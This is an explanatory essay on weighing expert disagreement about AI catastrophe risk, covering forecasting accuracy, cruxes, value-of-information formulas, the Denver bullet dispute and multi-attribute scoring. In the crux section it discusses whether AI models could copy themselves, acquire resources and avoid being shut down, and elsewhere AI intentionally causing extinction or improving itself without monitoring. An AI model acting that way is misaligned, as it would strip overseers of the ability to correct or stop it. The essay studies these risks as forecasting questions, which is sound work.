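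But the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts in both fields had expected faster progress than superforecasters had. The AI experts may therefore have forecast better partly because they were optimistic about technology in general and AI happened to progress quickly.

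Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good reason to combine forecasts even when nobody knows whose are best.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how worried people were about long-term risk. Many of those questions had little to do with AI, so skill at short-term forecasting may still be relevant. But for now, the result gives an adjudicator no grounds for preferring 0.38 percent to 3 percent.

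Waiting until 2100 would hardly help either. The first estimate implies a 99.62 percent chance that humanity survives the century, and the second implies a 97 percent chance. If someone started out thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right, humanity's survival would raise the probability that the first was better only from 50 to 50.7 percent.

Short-term forecasts are more useful for testing particular premises. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely because AI will improve slowly should reconsider after underestimating its progress several times. The same errors give less reason to reconsider if the person thinks extinction is unlikely because people would keep control of even very capable systems.

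The newer panel provides more of this evidence. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The panel's forecasts of AI's importance by 2040 have also risen. On a ten-level scale, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

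### The Riemann hypothesis and the Millennium Prize forecasts

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve one or substantially assist in solving it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of experts giving 10 percent or less and a quarter giving at least 50 percent.

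On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September. AI had therefore contributed to solving two of the seven little more than a year after the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that it would contribute to solving one by 2027.

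Even so, the 2027 forecast will almost certainly count as too high. The question depends on the Clay Institute accepting a solution, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication in a qualifying outlet. Mayland noticed this and put the chance for 2027 at 2 percent. The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If nothing qualifies by the end of 2027, the median expert scores 0.01 and Mayland 0.0004.

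The 2030 question is still open. The Riemann proof could qualify in November 2028 at the earliest, or later if the institute does not count a code release as publication. The only earlier prize, for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the proof. If a solution qualifies in time, the median forecast of 20 percent will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40 percent will score 0.36. If the institute is still deliberating at the deadline, the forecasts will score 0.04 and 0.16, and the forecasters who expected less of AI will appear to have been right.

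The panelists' written reasons are more informative here than the scores. Some gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule, so the proof does not count against them. Others doubted that AI could produce the necessary ideas. One expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". That view now looks mistaken, although people had a large part in the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The two groups would have been distinguishable if panelists had been asked separately when AI would help produce a valid proof and when the institute would accept one.

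### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible grounds for such an estimate. The first is the frequency of past events, which insurers use to estimate accident risk, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is a tested theory, like the one astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, but there is no comparable theory of AI catastrophe. The third is subjective judgment, which they regard as guesswork made to look precise. A forecaster's record cannot validate that judgment, because success in predicting common events is little evidence of skill in predicting very rare ones.

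Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, the tournament's organizers got estimates of extinction risk several orders of magnitude lower when they asked for odds of "1 in X", with examples of rare events, than when they asked for a percentage.

One reply is that a government has to act on some estimate, as a regulator does when permitting a system. Another is that the decision may not depend on which estimate is right. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is 500 times the chance of a catastrophic accident that engineers estimated for each of Weinberg's reactors, and extinction would be far worse. This argument is strong if 0.38 percent is roughly right or too low. But if the method inflates the answers, the true figure could be far below both estimates.

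Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible risk, and oppose restrictions that depend on the risk being high. Narayanan does not object to forecasting in general, since he co-authored the expert panel's 2025 report, and people can check the answers to most of its questions within a few years.

They are right about calculations that depend on the exact number. Multiplying 0.38 percent by eight billion people gives about 30 million expected deaths, and 3 percent gives 240 million. A policy that is worth its cost at the second figure but not the first needs some other justification. The estimates are still useful for finding out whether two people disagree about the danger, and roughly by how much.

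### Reporting a range instead of one number

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed reporting ranges of belief and plausibility, two terms from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. *Belief* is how far the evidence supports a claim, and *plausibility* is how far the evidence leaves the claim possible. Plausibility equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim.

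Suppose assessors judge that 10 percent of the weight of the evidence points to a system being unsafe, 60 percent points to it being safe, and 30 percent favors neither. The belief that it is unsafe is 10 percent, and the plausibility, which includes the 30 percent that favors neither, is 40 percent. A single probability of 25 percent would make this case look the same as one in which plenty of evidence pointed to 25 percent.

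A regulator can compare the range with the release threshold, D/(D + H), where D is the harm from a wrongful delay and H is the harm from a wrongful release. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, which is above the whole range, so the regulator should release the system. If a wrongful release is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent, which is below the range, so the regulator should delay. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25 percent, which is inside the range, so the regulator can't decide from the range alone and has to look for more evidence or choose how cautious to be.

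Somebody still has to judge how much of the evidence is undecided, and giving a range from 0 to 100 percent would be honest but not much help. Combining ranges from experts who disagree can also go badly wrong. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99 percent sure that it is a concussion. Each gives a brain tumor the remaining 1 percent. The theory's standard rule discards every combination on which the doctors conflict, so the combined result is 100 percent certainty of a tumor. When estimates of existential catastrophe are as far apart as 20 and 0.12 percent, publishing each group's range and reasons separately would be safer.

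## Finding evidence that would move both sides

The estimates of 20 and 0.12 percent come from a project to find out why the two groups disagreed and what evidence would bring them closer. It used *adversarial collaboration*, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute run a joint study, often with a neutral moderator, and agree beforehand which results would count for or against each side.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the method its name. In 2001, he and Ralph Hertwig published joint experiments on a common mistake about probability, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. After reading a description of a woman called Linda, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig had argued that the mistake largely disappears when people are asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. In the joint experiments, the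 mistake still appeared with some wordings, but the two men kept disagreeing about what this meant.

### Skeptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI in April and May 2023, after its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had produced little agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the attempt. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of it in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025).

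Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

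For eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for evidence that might change those views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The groups persuaded each other even less than these small changes suggest. The skeptics' mean forecast fell, from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited regulation or growing public attention to AI, and GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began.

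### How much an answer would change a belief

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main question. One crux for Lind might be whether the firms' server logs show hidden break-ins. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four.

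For each crux *C*, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely the catastrophe *U* would be if it did. The researchers calculated the remaining probability from the rule

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance and thinks a certain crux is 20 percent likely to happen. If the crux happening would lower their forecast to 6.2 percent, then their forecast if it does not happen must be (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062)/0.8, or 29.7 percent. The possible fall is four times as large as the possible rise but a quarter as likely, so the person expects no change on average, as anyone with consistent beliefs must.

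The study's *value of information* measures the expected size of the change in belief, whichever way it goes:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U | not C), P(U)).

*K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *a* is from an old one *b*:

K(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

With base-10 logarithms, the example gives 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. For someone at 25 percent, an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.244, so this crux is worth about 5 percent of the oracle. The median concerned participant's best crux was worth about the same percentage. The median skeptic's best crux was worth 9.5 percent of an oracle, though skeptics would learn less from the oracle because they were already nearly certain.

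An answer can change a belief without improving a decision. Suppose a regulator has the beliefs in the example. If a wrongful release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful delay, the regulator should delay whenever the probability that the AI system is unsafe is above 1 percent, so the answer would not change the decision. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and a fall to 6.2 percent would justify release. Knowing the answer before deciding would cut the expected harm from error from 0.75 to about 0.67 times the harm of a wrongful delay.

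### The best shared crux

The researchers also wanted questions that would bring opponents closer together. They measured the gap between two people's probabilities as

G(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a),

and defined the *value of discrimination* as the expected reduction in that gap:

VOD = G now − [q × G if C happens + (1 − q) × G if it does not].

Here *q* combines the two people's probabilities for the crux. The researchers calculate it by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the two odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. A negative VOD means learning the answer would probably drive the pair further apart.

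The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This crux was the most useful one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The table shows the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as a typical example, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

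| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

For this pair, *q* is 22.2 percent, and the expected value of *G* falls from 0.493 to 0.466, or about 5 percent. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, apparently because they applied the percentage fall in *G* to the gap in points.

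The expected convergence comes from the possibility that the answer is no, which would make Yael a little less worried and leave Blake almost unchanged. A yes would worry both of them more but move them further apart, because Yael's forecast would rise by 7.6 points and Blake's by only 0.02. The median skeptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1 to 1 percent, but thought there was only a 1 percent chance of a yes.

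Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1 percent. There would also be 70 years left after 2030 for things to go well or badly. But the answer to a single question can narrow a disagreement much more when people disagree about whether something will happen but agree on what it would mean. In an invented example from the study, Alice is 99 percent sure that human-level AI will arrive and Bob is 99 percent sure that it will not, but both would put the chance of doom at 60 percent if it did. Learning whether it arrives would remove about 40 percent of their disagreement, on average. Blake and Yael disagreed both about what would happen and about what it would mean.

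The METR question stays open until December 31, 2030, unless it is answered yes sooner. The hacking incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026 do not settle it, because an evaluator would have to establish all three abilities under real or closely simulated conditions.

### What each group wanted to know

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of a yes | Concerned: forecast after yes / no | Skeptics: chance of a yes | Skeptics: forecast after yes / no |
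|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
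| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is the median of separate answers, so the forecasts in a row do not average out as one person's would.

Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. News that alignment researchers had become less worried would greatly reassure the concerned group but would not move the median skeptic, so the answer would probably widen the gap. Economic growth, which people often bring up in arguments about AI, made no difference to the median member of either group.

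The answer to the mathematics question is probably already yes, though the formal result depends on a panel judging that AI found the key pieces of a solution. The question covered the Millennium Prize Problems and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Williams reported that independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. Based on the two groups' answers in 2023, a yes should hardly change either group's forecast. But people may be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, yet some lowered them during the project because policymakers were paying more attention.

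### Changing the quantity

At one participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about other outcomes and longer periods. "Severe harm" in the table includes extinction, the human population falling by more than half, and typical well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
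| Death of over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any severe harm by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

How much of the dispute was about definition and how much was about timing depends on whether the gap between the medians is measured as a ratio or a difference. Widening the definition from existential catastrophe to any severe harm cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6 but increases the difference by 7.5 percentage points. Extending the period to 1,000 years reduces both the ratio and the difference.

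The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100. The skeptics gave severe harm a 12 percent chance between 2100 and 2200 and a 20 percent chance in the eight centuries after that. Both groups thought it very likely (88 and 90 percent) that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. But they differed on when AI would have as much power over people as people have over other species. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected robots to lag behind software and many important tasks to still need people, and thought societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

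The two groups gave similar overall estimates for the next 1,000 years, but they feared different things. For the period to 2100, the concerned group gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, while the skeptics gave about 0.02 percent. But the skeptics gave a 4 percent chance that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state, compared with 2 percent from the concerned group. The groups could therefore support very different precautions despite their similar overall estimates.

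The skeptics in the survey did not dismiss the danger. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. For anyone who agrees, the remaining disagreement hardly affects which policy to choose.

### Why the debate changed so little

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason the groups disagreed. In a survey at the end, each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But the skeptics left out one argument that the concerned group gave for its own view, that human survival would require many things to go right.

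That omission matters because the two groups started from opposite assumptions. Skeptics tended to list the steps that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, and each has an even chance of happening given the ones before, the chance of extinction is about 3 percent. Concerned participants tended to list the steps that would have to go right for humanity to survive, which with the same number and odds puts the chance of extinction at about 97 percent. Both calculations are correct, so the answer depends on which outcome someone treats as the default. Skeptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time, while the concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

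The groups also differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments. Skeptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behavior, while the concerned group thought past experience was a poor guide to something so new. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, so the concerned group may not favor theory in general. Another replied that an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records is probably not good enough. That warning is reasonable, but those people earned their records mostly on questions about the next year or two.

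Both groups cared most about whether their peers would change their minds, so another possible explanation is that participants simply follow their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Arguments about AI risk change some people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend and answered immediately afterward, so the changes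 may not last. But the pattern suggests that the 2023 debate had so little effect partly because most of its participants had already heard the main arguments.

### Limits of the study

The organizers chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians do not represent AI experts or forecasters in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. A group of 11 is also small, and when the researchers resampled the participants to see how much the rankings depended on chance, only a few cruxes reliably kept their places.

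Nobody knows how accurately people can predict what an event would do to their beliefs, and some participants' predictions changed a great deal when they thought for longer. One question was about two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said these would raise their estimated chance of catastrophe to 37 percent. After an hour, the median was 17 percent, which was below their original forecast. The researchers also asked about each crux separately, so resolving several together might close more of the gap than resolving any one.

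### Agreeing on what to do

Two other opposing camps looked for points they already agreed on. In April 2025, one team published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect AI to bring gradual change, as earlier inventions did. That November, the two teams published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

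Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's economic effect to be comparable to the internet's, and think AI could still be failing at routine real-world tasks in 2029. They agree that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend, so safety cannot depend on training alone. They want developers to disclose more and accept independent audits, and governments to build the capacity to track the technology. They also think AI should not control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring.

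The *AI 2027* team still expects a very different future. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls its biggest disagreement with the other side "paradigmatic". It predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Finding out whether such a loop begins should move both sides, and the monitoring that both teams want would help to answer that question. The joint statement did not test anyone's forecast, but a regulator could adopt much of it without deciding which team is right.

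### Using language models to find cruxes

Finding good cruxes took the 2023 participants many hours, so it would help if language models could do it. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the cruxes in their own forecasts. They had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each and 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus about 30 times each. They then compared the forecasts to find factual questions that a model answered differently across attempts, where the answer could have changed its conclusion.

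When asked in advance which questions their forecasts would depend on, the models mostly named different questions from those on which their forecasts actually differed. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled lists did. For example, one model predicted that its forecasts about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt would depend on whether the company kept enough cash. The questions on which its forecasts actually differed included the airline's score on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk. Extracting cruxes from a single forecast worked better but still missed many.

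On Metaculus, the forecasts used web search results that the model had not seen when it named its cruxes, which could explain some of the mismatch, but for the basketball games it had the same scouting reports throughout. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones might do better. Reber and colleagues also cite a separate test, CruxBench, which scores a crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for choosing a moment at random.

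This suggests that an adjudicator should not rely only on the cruxes that experts name. Asking each expert for several forecasts with written reasons, then looking for where the reasons differ, might reveal others. However, none of this shows how well models can find cruxes between two people.

Models have also helped opponents design studies. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about how people judge the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate that share even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models organized each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers refined these into two studies and registered their plans in advance. The results showed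 the extra overestimation, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The researchers did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so it is unknown how much the models contributed.

Their dispute was easier than the one about extinction because an experiment could answer it directly. Some disputes about AI are like this too. Before anyone repeats the trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, both sides could agree on the tasks and the number of participants, and write down what they would conclude from each possible result.

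## Measuring values and combining them with the facts

Agreeing beforehand on what each result would mean can settle the factual part of a dispute. It doesn't help two people who expect the same results from a policy but value them differently. In the 1970s, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman tried to address both kinds of disagreement at once in a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use.

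### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974, the Denver police decided to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they said too often left a person able to shoot back. The chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which flatten on impact. Supporters said this made them better at stopping someone and less likely to pass through the body or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), minority groups and others objected that they were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. One proposal, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. The city held hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

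In *Science* in 1976, Hammond and Adelman described what happened next, and Dawes (1979) retells it in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. Hammond and Adelman thought the two sides had confused what a bullet should accomplish with what particular bullets do. Both groups were working outside their expertise, with politicians judging ballistics and ballistics experts making political judgments.

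They therefore split the work. Policymakers named three outcomes that mattered: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each outcome. In their ratings, serious injury and harm to bystanders both correlated with penetration depth, while stopping effectiveness correlated with the width of the entry wound. A bullet could therefore be better at stopping people without being more likely to cause serious injury or harm bystanders, a possibility neither side had allowed for in its arguments.

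The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the outcomes, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. Combining these weights with the experts' ratings identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one then in use and was less likely to injure them seriously or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's hollow-point. By Hammond and Adelman's account, the city council and all the other parties accepted the new bullet.

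### Why it worked, and what was easier than in AI

Equal weights were not neutral here. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell together, so the two acted almost as a single outcome with two thirds of the weight, leaving one third for stopping effectiveness. If Hammond and Adelman had merged them and kept the weights equal, stopping effectiveness would have had half. The police could have objected to the weighting, but the chosen bullet beat the old one on all three outcomes, so it would have scored higher under any set of positive weights.

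Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet when the experts' ratings of effectiveness and harm were taken together. Under any sensible weighting, the best bullet would have been one of those eight, but which one could still depend on the weights.

The factual questions in Denver were also unusually manageable. Laboratories can fire bullets under controlled conditions, as federal researchers were doing at the time for *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* (Dobbyn, Bruchey and Shubin, 1975). One council had the authority to decide, and it could have changed the bullet again if the new one did badly. In a dispute over releasing an AI model, nobody can test the effects on society in a laboratory, several governments may claim authority, and a company that publishes a model's inner workings cannot take them back. Often no option is better than the present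 situation in every way.

Even in Denver, the facts were disputed. Paust (1975), in *Letter from Paust to Town RE*, told the ACLU of Colorado that a "proposed Denver bullet" would transfer 290 foot-pounds of energy to the body, against 74 to 84 for the round most American police used. Paust judged the severity of a wound by the energy transferred, while Denver's experts had linked serious injury to penetration. It is unclear whether the proposed bullet was the one Hammond and Adelman picked. Even if it was, both claims could be true, because their baselines differ. Paust thought Denver's old bullet also transferred up to 3.6 times as much energy as a normal round, so a new one could be less harmful than the old one and still worse than what other cities used.

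Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, list the lessons Adelman later drew. Policymakers should be responsible for value judgments and technical experts for factual ones, and an explicit method should combine the two so that everyone can see what their own judgments imply. The case is good evidence that this can end an argument. The parties' acceptance of the new bullet doesn't show that it hurt fewer people, because evidence of that would have to come from shootings.

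### Scoring options and weighting outcomes

The general method is called *multi-attribute scoring*. For each outcome, the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 100, with the others in proportion. Each option's total is then

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃,

where the *v*'s are its scores on the outcomes and the *w*'s are weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the company in the invented software case can release its model to the public, release it only to vetted firms, or hold it back for a year. Rao and Lind agree on the forecasts for that year. Scores are in parentheses.

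| | Small firms protected | Additional hospital break-ins | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 10,000 (100) | 30 (0) | $4 million (60) |
| Vetted release | 6,000 (60) | 6 (80) | $10 million (0) |
| Hold for a year | 0 (0) | 0 (100) | $0 (100) |

They now need weights. *Swing weighting* asks people to weigh the change from each outcome's worst level to its best. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, guidance from the UK government, calls this the critical element of the method. Asking "How important are hospitals?" would not produce usable weights, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the choice affects three break-ins or 3,000.

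Rao and Lind each imagine an option that is worst on every outcome, protecting no firms, allowing 30 break-ins and costing $10 million. Each then chooses which outcome they would raise to its best level if they could improve only one. Rao would protect the 10,000 firms, and thinks preventing the 30 break-ins is worth half as much and saving the $10 million a sixth as much. Rao's weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lind would prevent the break-ins, and values protecting the firms half as much and saving the money a sixth as much.

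| | Rao's total | Lind's total |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | **66** | 36 |
| Vetted release | 60 | 66 |
| Hold for a year | 40 | **70** |

Rao and Lind rank the options in opposite orders given the same facts. Their weights show what they disagree about. Rao treats preventing one break-in as being as valuable as protecting about 167 firms, while Lind puts the figure at about 667. Arguing about those numbers is more useful than arguing about whether the other person cares about patients.

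Swing weights are valid only for the range they were set for. If a new forecast raised the number of break-ins after a public release from 30 to 300, public release would still score highest under Rao's old weights, by 66 to 65.4. But Rao judged one break-in to be as bad as leaving 167 firms unprotected. At that rate, the 270 additional break-ins would outweigh protecting 45,000 firms, and the release protects only 10,000, so Rao would need to set the weights again.

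Dawes argues that exact weights often matter little. If two qualities are unrelated, a ranking that counts the first double and one that counts the second double have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes says the result holds generally as long as the qualities are not negatively related. In hard policy choices they usually are negatively related, because the options that do the most good also carry the most risk. When the correlation between the qualities is −0.8, the correlation between the rankings falls to zero. In the table of options, protecting firms and preventing break-ins have a correlation of about −0.9, so swapping their weights reverses the order. Equal weights are therefore much less safe here than in Dawes's main examples, such as predicting students' grades.

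### When a gap in beliefs matters

People can also share values but disagree about probabilities, and that doesn't always lead them to different choices. Suppose a policy costs *C* and halves the chance of a harm *H*, measured in the same units. If *p* is the probability of the harm without the policy, the expected benefit is *pH*/2. The policy is worth adopting when

pH/2 > C, so p > 2C/H.

This resembles the rule for deciding whether to release a system by comparing how bad the two possible errors would be, except that it allows for a policy that only partly works. One person might put the probability at 1 percent and another at 20 percent.

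| Size of the harm | Threshold | Person at 1% | Person at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the cost | 0.2% | Favors it | Favors it |
| 20 times the cost | 10% | Opposes it | Favors it |
| 4 times the cost | 50% | Opposes it | Opposes it |

Their twentyfold disagreement affects the choice only when the harm is between 10 and 200 times the cost. Outside that range, an adjudicator doesn't need to resolve it. The skeptics ended their project at 0.12 percent and the concerned experts at 20 percent, but both groups should favor any policy that halves the risk if the catastrophe's harm would be more than about 1,700 times the policy's cost.

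Saying that the policy "halves" the risk assumes a causal claim, though. Someone who thinks it would remove only a twentieth of the risk has a threshold ten times as high, at 20C/H. Two people with the same *p* could disagree about the policy because only one of them expects companies to evade the rule.

### When only values differ

Now suppose both people put the probability at 5 percent and agree that the policy would halve it. They should adopt the policy if the harm is more than 40 times as bad as the policy's downsides. If one person considers it 100 times as bad and the other 10 times, the first will favor the policy and the second will oppose it.

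The dispute is purely about values only if they also agree on what the harm consists of. If the harm is 5,000 deaths and the policy costs $1 billion, the policy prevents 125 deaths on average (half of 5 percent of 5,000), at $8 million each. A person willing to spend up to $10 million to prevent a death should adopt it, and a person willing to spend only $5 million should not. More research on the probability might still change one person's mind about the policy, but they have no factual disagreement for it to resolve.

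People may not know which kind of dispute they are having. Smart, Morral and Schell (2021), in *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts*, found a way to check. They asked 173 people with a professional interest in American gun policy to rate 19 policies and estimate each one's effects on ten outcomes, including homicides, suicides, hunting and privacy. The respondents fell into two camps, 147 who favored restrictive laws and 26 who favored permissive ones.

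If the camps had different values, an expected fall in homicides should improve one camp's opinion of a policy more than the other's. Smart and colleagues tested this with a statistical model and found almost no difference. Both camps most wanted to reduce firearm suicides and homicides, but they disagreed about what would reduce them. The median permissive expert thought buying a gun cut the owner's risk of being murdered by 25 percent, while the median restrictive expert thought it raised the risk by 10 percent.

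The finding is less clear for taxes on guns and ammunition and for limits on how many guns a person can buy. The camps agreed more than usual about the measurable effects of these policies but still rated them very differently. Permissive experts saw a moderate or major threat to privacy and the right to bear arms, while the median restrictive expert saw none. In the survey, this counts as a difference in expected effects. But whether a tax threatens a right depends on what someone thinks the right includes, so some disagreement about values may have entered the model as disagreement about facts.

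### When research is worth its cost

The measure used to find cruxes counted how far an answer would move someone's beliefs. A study's *decision value* is instead the expected improvement in the choice:

value = expected result of the best choice after seeing the findings − expected result of the best choice now.

A study has no decision value if none of its possible findings would change the choice. Otherwise, it is worth doing only when the expected improvement outweighs the resources it uses and the losses from waiting.

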